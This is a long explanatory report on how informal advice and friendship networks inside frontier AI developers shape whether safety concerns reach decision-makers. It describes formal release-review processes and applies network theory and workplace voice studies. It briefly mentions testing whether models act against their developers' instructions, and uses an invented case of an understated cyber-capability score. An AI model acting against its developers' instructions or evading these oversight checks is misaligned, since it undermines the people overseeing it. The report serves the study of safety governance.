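# How informal influence networks inside AI developers shape safety decisions

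## How an AI company decides that a model is safe, on paper and in practice

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, are the best known. Before one of these companies releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems, and whether it might act against its developers' instructions. Someone then judges whether the results are good enough. That judgement is a safety decision, which is a choice about whether to release, delay, restrict, test, monitor or fund something because of possible harm. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened security and monitoring around them. Its largest planned training run stayed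 on hold for longer, as the company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

All three companies publish documents about how they make such decisions. The documents cover tests, reports and, in varying detail, who signs off. They barely cover the private advice, friendships and old loyalties through which colleagues also influence one another. Such influence could affect whether an employee raises a safety concern, meaning a claim that a model, test, release or practice could cause serious harm, and whether someone with authority acts on it.

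### The formal route

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most severe risks, staff run automated tests on every covered model before release and report the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could create an unprecedented kind of risk. The group can also ask for a deeper study. If a model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends release, more testing or stricter conditions.

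The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. This person can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security, a condition that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed the company to restructure.

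Ordinary employees can take part in this process in two ways. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can use a separate policy on raising concerns to report a suspected violation of the framework or a worry about how colleagues are applying it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists employee escalation as one way of detecting a safety incident. This companion document addresses Californian and European law and refers readers to the older framework for the details of who decides.

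Parts of this process are changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The company was still using the framework on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and said the company was working on a framework to codify the practice. If OpenAI adopts this, it will make some decisions during training that it now makes before release. Reporting lines have also changed. After a disputed press report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, a spokesperson told The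 Next Web that the research leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. These two bodies usually just receive the decision, but their approval is necessary when the case for going ahead depends heavily on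 the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

I would expect the forwarding of internal criticism to matter more than it looks.

If a colleague objects in writing, the objection goes to the directors with the report, even if both executives disagree with it. Staff can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer and, if the complaint is about that officer, a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

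Google's decision process is harder to follow. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers testing at length, but the governance section is a single paragraph that mentions "escalation procedures" without naming a person or body that decides. Other documents name some of the bodies involved. Google (2026) says Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews ethics and safety assessments. It is unclear how a concern would pass between these bodies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

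### What the chart leaves out

At OpenAI one person makes the final decision, and at Anthropic two people do. The decision therefore depends heavily on whom those people listen to, which the rules only partly determine. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group when Obsolete published *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, had been at the company for five years. Anyone who has been there that long has working relationships that don't depend on a one-year committee term.

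Researchers call the advice, trust, friendship and influence among staff that the organisation chart does not show an informal network. An engineer may report to a manager in another city but rely on the judgement of a former classmate two departments away. The simplest component of the network is an advice tie, in which one person turns to another for help or judgement on work. A new analyst who shows every draft to the same older colleague before the manager sees it has an advice tie to that colleague, who may well not ask the analyst for advice in return.

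A clique is a group whose members are all tied to one another, such as four researchers from the same university laboratory who still eat lunch together. A broker links people or groups that otherwise have little or no contact. A product manager who still talks to former colleagues on the safety team is a broker if nobody else talks to both teams. Centrality measures how well placed a person is, either by the number of ties they have or by how many paths between other people run through them. The two measures can give different results. An assistant with only two ties, one to the laboratory and one to the chief executive, scores low on the first measure but may score very high on the second.

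Voice means raising a problem or suggestion at work with someone who might act on it, as when a nurse tells a surgeon that a dose looks wrong. Complaining only to a friend outside the hospital does not count. Silence means withholding a concern, as when the nurse notices the dose but says nothing, assuming the surgeon has a reason for it. A nurse who never noticed the dose is not silent in this sense.

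Anthropic regulates personal ties only for external reviewers of a Risk Report, who may not have family, romantic or shared-living relationships with anyone at the company. The internal review procedure has no matching rule, and one seems unworkable because colleagues become friends and some of them live together.

The number of people involved is probably small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, offered a "rough estimate" that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner has around 300 seats, so the comparison suggests hundreds of people rather than thousands. This is an order of magnitude at best, because a proper count would depend on whether to include roles such as the engineers who guard a model against theft or the researchers who train it to refuse dangerous requests, and companies classify these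 roles differently. If the estimate is roughly right, many safety staff can know each other personally, and much of their communication can pass through a few relationships.

### Raising a concern and acting on it

When employees keep quiet about a safety concern, the result can look the same from outside as when executives ignore one, because in both cases the company releases the model and nobody hears of an objection. The two problems have different causes and need different remedies. An anonymous reporting line may help an employee who fears retaliation, but it does nothing about an executive who reads the report and puts it aside.

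A company can act on a concern without agreeing with it. Testers are sometimes wrong, and an executive who examines a warning, finds it weak and releases the model has made a safety decision. Outsiders may struggle to distinguish a considered rejection from neglect, because both can leave the same public record. Concerns that nobody raised are even harder to study because they usually leave no record. Even a visible decision may reveal little about its origins. OpenAI announced its August slowdown, but The Next Web pointed out that the company had not said who made the decision.

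An invented case shows how deciding that a model is safe can differ on paper and in practice. Ruth tests models at a company with rules like OpenAI's. Two days before a launch, she sees that the new model has solved fewer hacking tasks than its predecessor, which is odd for a stronger model. It appears from the logs that the test software cut off many attempts before the model had finished. The company considers the model to be below the High threshold because of the low score, and Ruth thinks there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the score is wrong.

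On the formal route, Ruth tells her team lead, who sends a correction to the advisory group. The chair asks for a new run of the tests, and the group recommends a delay. The chief executive accepts or overrules the recommendation, and the board committee may look at the decision afterwards. The concern can be dropped at any stage. The lead may think it too minor to pass on, or the group may find the evidence too weak to delay a launch. Time is also short. OpenAI has a fast track for urgent cases, but it reserves this for the rare occasions when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, and someone would have to judge that a one-in-three doubt about a test qualifies. The general forum would suit Ruth's case better than Anthropic's channel for policy breaches, because as far as she knows nobody has broken a rule.

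On the informal route, Ruth makes no formal record. She messages Daniel, a friend who helped build the test software. If Daniel tells her that the cut-offs are a known quirk, she will probably drop the matter, and if he is wrong, nobody above him will learn that she had a question. Suppose instead that Daniel is also worried and mentions it to Ingrid, who works on the product launch and once shared an office with the chair of the advisory group. Ingrid phones the chair that evening, and the team reruns the tests overnight, sooner than it would have through the formal process. But Ingrid also wants the launch to go ahead. She might tell the chair only that there is "some noise in the cyber numbers", and the chair, who trusts her, might not ask any more about it.

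The same three ties produce both the rescue and the failure. The two routes also mix in practice. For example, Ruth may file a report, and the chair may open it first because of Ingrid's call.

### What kind of evidence there is

To find out how often real concerns travel like Ruth's, a researcher would want a map of who asks whom for advice at a frontier AI developer and whom the decision-makers listen to. The frameworks described above don't show this. Mapping it would require either a survey asking employees which colleagues they consult or records of who messages whom. The company controls access to both and has reasons to refuse, because the map would expose private relationships and show rivals whom to recruit.

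The case therefore has to draw on two other kinds of evidence. The first comes from banks, hospitals, aerospace firms and other workplaces that have given researchers far more access, and from accident investigations that have traced in detail how particular warnings were passed on. The second comes from AI developers themselves, much of it from public disputes, including sworn testimony and the accounts of former employees. This evidence concerns the right companies, but it overrepresents disputes that ended in court, because concerns that colleagues settle in conversation leave no documents.

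Findings from older industries should also be applied to AI developers with care. Aircraft engineers can often rely on an established standard for how much load a part must bear, but AI testers have fewer such standards, and Google concedes that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When testers have to rely more on judgment, a trusted colleague's opinion may well count for more, so informal ties could influence decisions more at an AI developer than at an aircraft manufacturer. This is a guess based on the nature of the work, and it can't be confirmed from the companies' published rules.

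## What network theory predicts about the path of a warning

Sociologists and economists have developed theories of informal influence since the 1970s, mostly to explain failing firms, riots, job searches and promotions. None of the best-known theories is about safety warnings, but they can be used to make fairly definite predictions about who will raise a warning and how far it will get, though some of these predictions contradict each other.

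### Leaving, speaking and waiting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Leaving means a job search and the loss of colleagues, while complaining takes time and may make enemies. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so makes voice more likely, though a loyal employee may also wait quietly for things to improve.

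The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who could leave. But once the engineer leaves, the company has one fewer critic, and Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. If safety researchers can easily find equally good work at a rival company, his theory predicts that the most worried will tend to leave early and that their former teams will then raise fewer concerns. A lasting rise in internal objections after a wave of departures would be evidence against his theory.

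Hirschman was interested in how much the leavers cared. In a network it also matters whom they knew.

### Seven people and one go-between

Imagine a company with seven employees. A, B and C test models, and all three have ties to one another. E, F and G plan launches and also all have ties to one another. D has only two ties, one to C and one to E. If A finds a fault, the shortest path for a warning to reach G is through C, D and E. There are nine ways to pair a tester with a launch planner, and the shortest path between every pair runs through D.

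If D resigns, the company falls into two groups of three with no tie between them. The testers can still discuss the fault among themselves or file an official report, but no informal warning will reach the launch team. If A resigns instead, B and C can still reach everyone. So Hirschman's prediction needs an addition: after a broker leaves, concerns should reach other teams less often, even if just as many people are worried.

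The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gap between two such groups a structural hole. People on either side may know that the others exist, as Burt explains in *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, but they concentrate on their own work and don't follow what the others are doing. He measures how little room a person's contacts leave for brokerage with an index called constraint:

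C(i) = Σⱼ [ p(i,j) + Σ_q p(i,q) × p(q,j) ]²

Here i is the person whose constraint we want, j is each of that person's contacts in turn, and q is any other contact. The term p(i,j) is the share of i's ties that goes to j. The inner sum adds i's indirect dependence on j, which exists when i has a tie to q and q has a tie to j.

D has two contacts, so each gets a share of 1/2. They have no tie to each other, so the inner sum is zero and D's constraint is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.50. A also has two contacts, B and C, but they know each other. A third of C's ties go to B, so A's dependence on B is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3. Half of B's ties go to C, so A's dependence on C is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. Squaring and adding these gives 4/9 + 9/16, or about 1.01. A and D have the same number of ties, but A's constraint is about twice as high.

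| Person | Ties | Shortest paths between other people that run through them | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F, G | 2 each | 0 each | 1.01 each |
| C, E | 3 each | 8 each | 0.61 each |
| D | 2 | 9 | 0.50 |

C and E are nearly as important as D. If C left, A and B would lose contact with everyone else. A researcher who only counted ties would pick C and E as the central people and overlook D.

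Burt's theory predicts that people with low constraint will hear about problems in other teams early, and that warnings will travel furthest where such people exist. His own evidence is about careers. In five groups of managers (841 observations in all), those with low constraint tended to get better evaluations, earlier promotions or higher pay, depending on what he could measure in each group. These outcomes mostly benefit the broker, so a position that helps D's career could still be a bad place for a warning to pass through.

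The index also has a problem. Johnson and Sasson (2026), in *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, simulated more than 80,000 plausible networks and found that differences in constraint come overwhelmingly from how many direct ties people have and how evenly they divide their activity among them. Whether the contacts know one another makes little difference. The problem doesn't show up in the seven-person company because A and D have the same number of ties. But in a clique of eight people, Burt's formula gives each member a constraint of about 0.49, slightly lower than D's, even though none of them bridges anything. If a survey found that employees with low constraint pass on more warnings, it might have found only that people with many contacts do. Counting shortest paths avoids this mistake, since no shortest path runs through any member of the clique. Johnson and Sasson leave open whether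 Burt's underlying theory is right.

Even a perfect measure of D's position would not show what D does with it. *Network Brokerage*, a 2020 research review by Kwon and colleagues, describes brokerage as something a person in such a position does, and D could hold the position and do nothing. Burt notes that brokers can show different beliefs to each side and may, for strategic reasons, pass on "accurate, ambiguous, or distorted information." Ingrid's "some noise in the cyber numbers" would be an example.

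A broker who blocks a warning may do more damage than one who has left. If D has left, A knows that the launch team hasn't heard about the fault and can look for another route. If D listens, nods and then does nothing, A may think that D is handling it. Even honest go-betweens can lose part of a warning. If C, D and E each pass it on intact nine times out of ten, G receives it intact about 73% of the time.

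### What a clique does to its members

David Krackhardt, who studies informal organisation, examines how a shared third contact affects a pair. Two people have a Simmelian tie if they are close to each other and both are close to the same third person. The tie is named after the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that a third person changes the nature of a relationship. Two friends who disagree can settle the matter privately or stop speaking. In a group of three, two members can outvote the other, and everyone learns how the others behave.

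Krackhardt (2007), in *The Power of Simmelian Ties in Organizations*, questioned the usual assumption that aggregating ties is the best way to represent a network. A list of who knows whom records A's tie to B and D's tie to C in the same way, even though A and B both know C and nobody else knows both C and D. According to Wikipedia's *Simmelian tie*, a weak source but one that agrees with the general argument, ties like the one between A and B bind people to the group's norms, and Krackhardt stressed that belonging to more cliques restricts a person more.

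Krackhardt's argument conflicts with Burt's when a broker is close to both sides. Suppose D befriends A, B, F and G and so becomes a full member of both cliques. D's constraint falls from 0.50 to 0.46 because D now has six contacts. Everyone else's is 0.81, so D is still the freest person in the company by Burt's measure. Krackhardt's argument implies that D is now the most restricted, because D has to respect the testers' norms in front of the testers and the launch team's in front of the launch team. If Krackhardt is right, people who belong fully to two teams should pass on less unwelcome news than people with one loose tie to each.

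James Coleman, another sociologist, saw more value in dense groups. As Burt explains Coleman's argument, when everyone in a network knows everyone else, which Coleman called closure, nobody can cheat a colleague without the others finding out, so trusting people is less risky. A can tell B about a half-formed doubt, because C would hear about it if B used the doubt against A. But the same connections let the group punish A if it disapproves of raising doubts. Burt reports that closure is associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust.

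Whether a clique protects a dissenter should therefore depend on what its members already approve of. A close team would probably support A if it takes pride in finding faults, but if it takes pride in never missing a launch date, it might get A to conform faster than a group of strangers would. A researcher who measured only each team's density could average the two effects and conclude that density doesn't matter.

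### How many others have to speak first

People hold back partly because of norms and partly because of what they see others do. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. (This is unrelated to the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework.) At the threshold, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes, and he expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

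Suppose that ten employees privately think a launch should wait, but each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must object before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but the other nine would stay silent because each needs at least two others to speak first. An executive who counted objections would see widespread opposition in the first case and a single objector in the second, although the two groups are almost identical.

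In general, r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower and r(t) is the share who have spoken by time t. The process stops once r = F(r). Granovetter shows that sudden jumps also occur with less contrived thresholds. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve centered on 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone riots when it is just above.

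All this assumes that people can see everyone else. Suppose instead that the ten employees with thresholds 0 to 9 are split into two cliques of five and see only their own clique's members. The clique without the threshold-0 person stays silent, so at most five people speak. All five do if the other clique has thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but only one does if it has 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the cliques are assigned at random, the people with thresholds 0 and 1 end up together four times in nine. Otherwise, only one person speaks.

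Friendship can have a similar effect. Granovetter describes someone in a crowd of 100 who will join once half have joined. Only 48 have joined so far, but they include 15 of this person's 20 friends, and this person counts friends double. The share therefore seems to be 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Friendship can also hold someone back. If only five of the 20 friends had joined, the share would seem to be 44%, and a person with a threshold of 45% would stay out even though 48% had joined. Granovetter's team also simulated friendships among 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. All 100 would riot if they were strangers, but with friendships the most common result for most settings was one rioter.

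Cliques can also help dissent spread if people respond to the share of colleagues who speak up rather than the number. In the example of ten employees after the change, when only one speaks, the thresholds can be read as percentages: 0, 20, 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 90. In the full group, one speaker is 10%, and nobody follows. If the five people with the lowest thresholds form a clique, the same speaker is 20% of the people they see. Two more join, which makes 60%, and then the last two join, so five people speak instead of one. Whether small, close teams help people speak up may therefore depend on whether employees respond to numbers or shares, which can't be determined from the theory.

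Granovetter's model predicts that teams with nearly the same private worries will produce very different numbers of objections. The model is hard to refute because almost any number of objections fits some set of thresholds. A fair test would measure the thresholds first, perhaps by asking employees how many colleagues would have to object before they did. It would also have to establish who could see whose objections, because ten employees who file confidential reports can't prompt one another to object if none of them knows about the other nine.

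In the 1990s, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people under social pressure often go beyond keeping quiet and express views they don't hold, which he called preference falsification. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, cite his work on the fear of social disapproval, one of several obstacles that can keep people with a shared interest from acting together. If an engineer who considers a launch reckless says in the meeting that it looks fine, the next doubter has one more apparent opponent. If many people do this, a consensus can look solid and then collapse within days of the first open objection. Kuran's theory also predicts that employees will express more worry anonymously than by name. If their anonymous and named answers matched, silence in the meeting would more likely mean agreement.

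### When one source is not enough

A person may need to hear a warning from several people before believing it, not only before feeling safe repeating it. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which one contact can transmit, from complex ones, which require contact with at least two different people. Colds and football scores spread as simple contagions, while joining a risky protest is usually complex. For a complex contagion, hearing from the same colleague five times still counts as one source.

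Centola and Macy suggest four reasons why people might need more than one source. An action may become easier or more useful as others join. A surprising story is more credible when different people tell it. An action can seem legitimate when friends take part, and emotion builds in gatherings. The first three reasons seem to fit a safety concern well. An employee who hears from one person that a model is dangerous may wonder whether that person is mistaken and whether it is acceptable to agree.

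Suppose that in the seven-person company with its original ties, A and B have seen the fault, and everyone else needs to hear about it from two people before taking it seriously. C hears from A and B and is convinced, but D hears only from C and isn't convinced. The warning stops at D, even though D is still in place and hasn't hidden anything.

Making D a full member of both cliques adds four ties but gets the warning only one step further. D now hears it from A, B and C, but E, F and G each need two sources and hear it only from D. Connecting B to D, C to E, and D to F adds only three ties and gets the warning to everyone. D hears from B and C, E from C and D, F from D and E, and G from E and F. At least three new ties are needed, because giving D, E, F and G two sources each takes eight ties and the original network supplies five.

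Centola and Macy call this kind of overlap between groups the width of a bridge. In their models, long ties, which connect people who are far apart in the network, can slow a contagion when people need more sources. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later restatement of the theory, explains that strong ties tend to create wide bridges because they cluster together, and that wide bridges can also form between people who live far apart. A company with offices in two cities could in principle have a wide bridge between them, but a single manager who flies back and forth would not be enough to create one.

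*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) disputes the conclusion about long ties. If people sometimes act with less support than they normally need, long ties speed up the spread, and anyone who wants to increase it should add long ties rather than connect people who already share contacts. The assumption seems realistic, since few people apply a strict rule about how many colleagues must support a warning before they act on it. But a warning before a launch may not have time to benefit. In the original seven-person company, D, E and then either F or G would each have to act with less support than usual, all within a few days.

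Which theory applies may depend on the warning. One competent person can confirm from Ruth's logs that the test software cut off attempts, so this part of her concern could pass through a single broker. The judgement that the company should therefore delay the launch is harder to check and riskier to endorse, so it probably needs several backers. If so, single brokers will spread reports of reproducible faults across a company much better than they spread judgements about risk. This would be a problem for AI developers, because their testers have to rely heavily on judgement.

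### News or support

Burt and Coleman recommend nearly opposite networks. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, argues that opinion varies more between groups than within them, so people with contacts in several groups are more familiar with alternatives. People in a dense group tend to hear the same things and think alike, so four testers who trained in the same laboratory might all overlook the same flaw. Coleman's argument for dense groups is that people cooperate better when they share norms and can enforce them. *Trapped in Your Own Net?*, a study of managers at a computer manufacturer's Italian subsidiary, sets out the conflict between the two views: cohesive ties may support cooperation, or they may make it harder to adapt when the work changes.

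The two views are easier to reconcile for a warning than for a career, because a warning requires people to do several different things. An employee needs a contact in another team to learn about a fault there, and may then need three friends who will back them up when they tell the chief executive that a launch should stop. Burt's later *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012) divides the benefits similarly. Brokers gain information, while closed networks produce trust and reputation.

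He also combines them, arguing that a team should do best when its members are close to one another and have separate contacts outside it. For a safety team, this would mean that several members each know different people in product teams and senior management. A close team that reaches the executives only through its head may be very good at agreeing on a concern, but it depends on that one person to deliver it, just as the seven-person company depends on D.

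The hardest case to predict is a well-connected employee who alone holds an unpopular concern. Burt's theory implies that the concern will reach a decision-maker early. If Centola and Macy are right, it may arrive early but change nothing until a second person independently raises it. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher would need to know when each concern arrived, how many people had backed it by then, and what the decision-maker did next. Counting the concerns that reached an executive would not be enough, because a warning the executive heard from one trusted friend and then forgot would count as a success.

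## Surveys and message records that map workplace networks

To test these theories in a real company, a researcher first has to find out who talks to whom, usually with a network survey. Each employee gets a list of colleagues and ticks the people they go to for advice, and the researcher combines the answers into a map. In *Informal Networks*, a guide for managers, Krackhardt and Hanson (1993) recommend mapping advice, trust and everyday communication separately. Two of their sample questions would suit a study of safety concerns: who would you trust to keep a worry about work confidential, and who would you recruit to support a proposal that might be unpopular?

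Maps of advice and trust can look very different. In one of Krackhardt and Hanson's cases, a computer company that they disguise with invented names, many colleagues went to an engineer called Tom Harris for technical advice, but he had only one trust tie. The chief executive put Harris in charge of a task force, which made no progress until a better-trusted colleague joined him as co-leader. The chief executive also believed that the head of the main design group was at the centre of the group's trust network, but the survey put that manager at the edge. Krackhardt and Hanson had worked with the companies they describe, so these cases are illustrations rather than tests. Still, an executive at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake about a head of safety, because the executive rarely sees how that person's team behaves when nobody senior is present.

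### Turning answers into a map

*Knowledge and Networks* describes a survey of a 116-person technology firm. The researchers measured a person's advice centrality by counting the colleagues who said they turned to that person for advice. They also recorded who was a supervisor, because people may defer to a supervisor who controls rewards, whatever they think of the supervisor's advice.

Survey answers need checking because some people tick everyone to avoid giving offence. To address this, Krackhardt counted a tie only if both people reported it. Aarstad, in *Assessing How Advice And Friendship Ties Form Cohesive And Non-Redundant Networks*, describes how this worked at Silicon Systems, a pseudonym for a firm of 36 people. Employees said whom they would go to for help and who would come to them, and both people's answers had to match. Three employees didn't take part, so Aarstad accepted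 ties to them if the other person reported the tie.

Such choices can change the result. Suppose that in the seven-person company where D alone links the testers to the launch planners, people remember to tick a real contact 80% of the time. If both sides must report a tie, each real tie has a 64% chance of appearing, and both of D's ties appear only 41% of the time, so the map will usually show two groups with no route between them. If one person's report is enough, both ties appear 92% of the time. But if people also tick 5% of the colleagues they don't really talk to, this looser rule adds about one false tie, which will probably run directly from a tester to a launch planner and make D look unnecessary as a link.

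The relationship a survey asks about also matters. Aarstad compared advice and friendship ties at Silicon Systems and among 21 managers at a machinery firm. Relative to chance, friendships were more likely than advice ties to form closed triangles. They were also more likely to make one person a broker, linking two others who had no tie to each other, and this difference was larger. A survey that asks only about advice could therefore miss many brokers.

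*Assessing the Political Landscape* (Krackhardt, 1990) tested whether employees at Silicon Systems who understood the firm's networks were seen as more powerful. Employees described who went to whom for advice and who was friends with whom, and Krackhardt compared each description with the map of confirmed ties. People with a more accurate picture of the advice network had a stronger reputation for power among their colleagues, even after he allowed for their rank and their own position in the network. Accuracy about friendships showed no such link. *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power* (Kilduff and Krackhardt, 2008) suggests that such knowledge might help because it is useful to know not only who is powerful but also whom each powerful person influences and whether they act together.

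Knowing the network would help Ruth, the tester with doubts about a hacking score. If she knows that Ingrid once shared an office with the chair of the advisory group, she can choose whether to raise her doubts through Ingrid or bypass her. But Krackhardt studied one small firm at one point in time, and powerful people may know more about the network because everyone tells them things, rather than being powerful because they know more.

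### Whether well-placed employees speak up more

In *When and why do central employees speak up?*, Venkataramani and Tangirala (2010) studied 184 bank employees in 42 work groups. They measured each employee's workflow centrality, or how much the group's work depends on that person. For example, a loan officer whose figures three colleagues need before they can start is more central than one who works alone. Central employees tended to have more personal influence in their groups, and people with more influence spoke up more. The link between centrality and influence was stronger for employees who performed well, and the link between influence and speaking up was stronger for those who identified with their group.

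Venkataramani, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Social networks and employee voice*, found the same basic pattern among 185 employees in 43 teams. They mapped who avoided whom, as well as friendship and workflow ties. Workflow centrality was less strongly linked to voice among employees whom many teammates avoided, and in teams whose members avoided the leader. The link was stronger in teams where the leader was central to the friendship network.

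These results suggest that a formal rule could change informal influence. Testers stay at the edge of the workflow if a company lets its launch team go ahead without their results, because few people depend on them. Requiring the launch team to wait for the results would make the testers central, even if their friendships stayed the same. But colleagues may start to avoid a tester who keeps holding them up, and the tester's central position should then do less to encourage speaking up. This is an extrapolation from teams whose work may have been nothing like model testing.

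It is also unclear whether centrality causes voice. Voice may lead to centrality if an employee who speaks up well gains influence and colleagues start to rely on that person. Measuring both at two points in time would help show which comes first. The explanation from the bank study would look stronger if centrality in January predicted a rise in voice by June, but voice in January did not predict a rise in centrality.

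*Who speaks up to whom?* (Pauksztat, Steglich and Wittek, 2011) found nearly the opposite in three Dutch preschools. Staff reported in two surveys whom they spoke to about problems at work, and a statistical model estimated what made a link between two particular people more likely. Staff were more likely to speak to someone who ranked higher, was on their own team, or had a good relationship with them. But the more ties a speaker had, the less likely that speaker was to raise a problem with any given colleague.

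The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the bank study measured how much other people's work depends on an employee, while the preschool study counted an employee's ties. An employee with more ties can also speak up more overall, even if they are less likely to raise a problem with any one colleague. Someone with ten contacts and a one-in-five chance of raising a problem with each reaches two people on average, while someone with three contacts and a two-in-five chance reaches 1.2.

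Evidence from the United States fits the bank study better, but it is weaker. *How can developing information sharing networks engage employees in the workplace*, from the Institute for Public Relations, summarises a 2022 online survey of 400 full-time employees. Those who exchanged information with more coworkers, and with coworkers at more levels of seniority, were more likely to speak up. However, these employees described both their own networks and their own behaviour. *Perceiving the political landscape* (Johnson and Orbach, 2002) cites earlier studies in which people tended to see themselves as more central than they were. If some of the 400 exaggerated both their contacts and their outspokenness, the two would appear correlated even if they were unrelated.

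Pauksztat (2010), in *Speaking up in organizations. Four studies on employee voice*, notes that the supposed causes of voice often have different effects from one study to the next. Surveys and interviews at two large Dutch public organisations suggested that this is partly because a problem may concern one employee or many. Social relations affected voice in general, but not whether one or a few employees spoke up for others as well as for themselves.

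This matters for AI developers because many safety concerns are shared. If a company cuts the time for testing, every tester has the same problem. The tester who speaks to management for the group may not be the best-connected one, so a researcher who used a network map to predict the spokesperson could easily pick the wrong person.

### Who hears it

Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, directly mapped who spoke up to whom instead of inferring it from advice or friendship. They surveyed 801 employees and their managers in 93 branches of nine American credit unions, with a 92% response rate. Employees ticked the coworkers and managers to whom they spoke up with ideas or proposals. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance.

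The table shows how far a branch's rating moved, on average, when each measure rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between branches. The ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. Each change is Detert and colleagues' estimate multiplied by the measure's standard deviation.

| Pattern of voice | Change in the branch's rating |
|---|---|
| More of the branch's own staff speak to its manager | +0.42 |
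| More staff from other branches speak to its manager | +0.34 |
| More of the staff speak to one another | −0.24 |
| Staff direct their ideas at one or two particular coworkers | −0.29 |
| More of the staff speak to managers of other branches | −0.03 (no clear effect) |

Detert and colleagues attribute the pattern to the listener's power. Managers can act on what they hear, but coworkers usually can't, so talk among coworkers takes time and may spread frustration. If the researchers are right, a respected tester who hears everyone's doubts could be a problem for a safety team unless the tester passes them on.

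They concede they can't rule out another explanation. Staff in a struggling branch have more problems to discuss, and people may prefer to bring ideas to a manager who is already successful. The executives' ratings are also subjective. *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which an individual's voice correlated at 0.59 with other people's judgements of that person's performance, but at only 0.09, which was not statistically significant, with objective measures.

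The number of employees who spoke to the manager predicted the rating, but how often they spoke did not. This fits Centola and Macy's theory that people may need to hear a warning from several sources. But the results depend on how Detert and colleagues defined a tie. They counted one even if someone spoke up only "seldom", and when they counted only people who spoke up frequently, all the associations disappeared.

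Their data also give a reason not to assume that a map of who seeks advice from whom shows where concerns go. Across the branches, the number of employees who asked the manager for advice had almost no correlation (0.09) with the number who brought the manager ideas. These are branch totals, so individual employees might still have preferred to speak up to their advisers.

Before the credit union survey, the same researchers collected written accounts from 117 managers and professionals in many industries, all former students on executive business courses. Where the order of events was clear, people had already discussed 46% of the issues they raised with their boss with someone else, and in 89% of those cases a coworker had heard first. The share discussed earlier was 70% for issues raised with managers outside the speaker's chain of command. In about half of the accounts that described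 speaking to a coworker, the speaker wanted to check an idea or find support for it.

Ruth's message to Daniel is an example of this. The accounts show that people who go on to speak to someone with power often make such a check first, but not how often a coworker talks somebody out of a valid concern. Measuring that would require following concerns from the moment people first had them, including the ones they later dropped.

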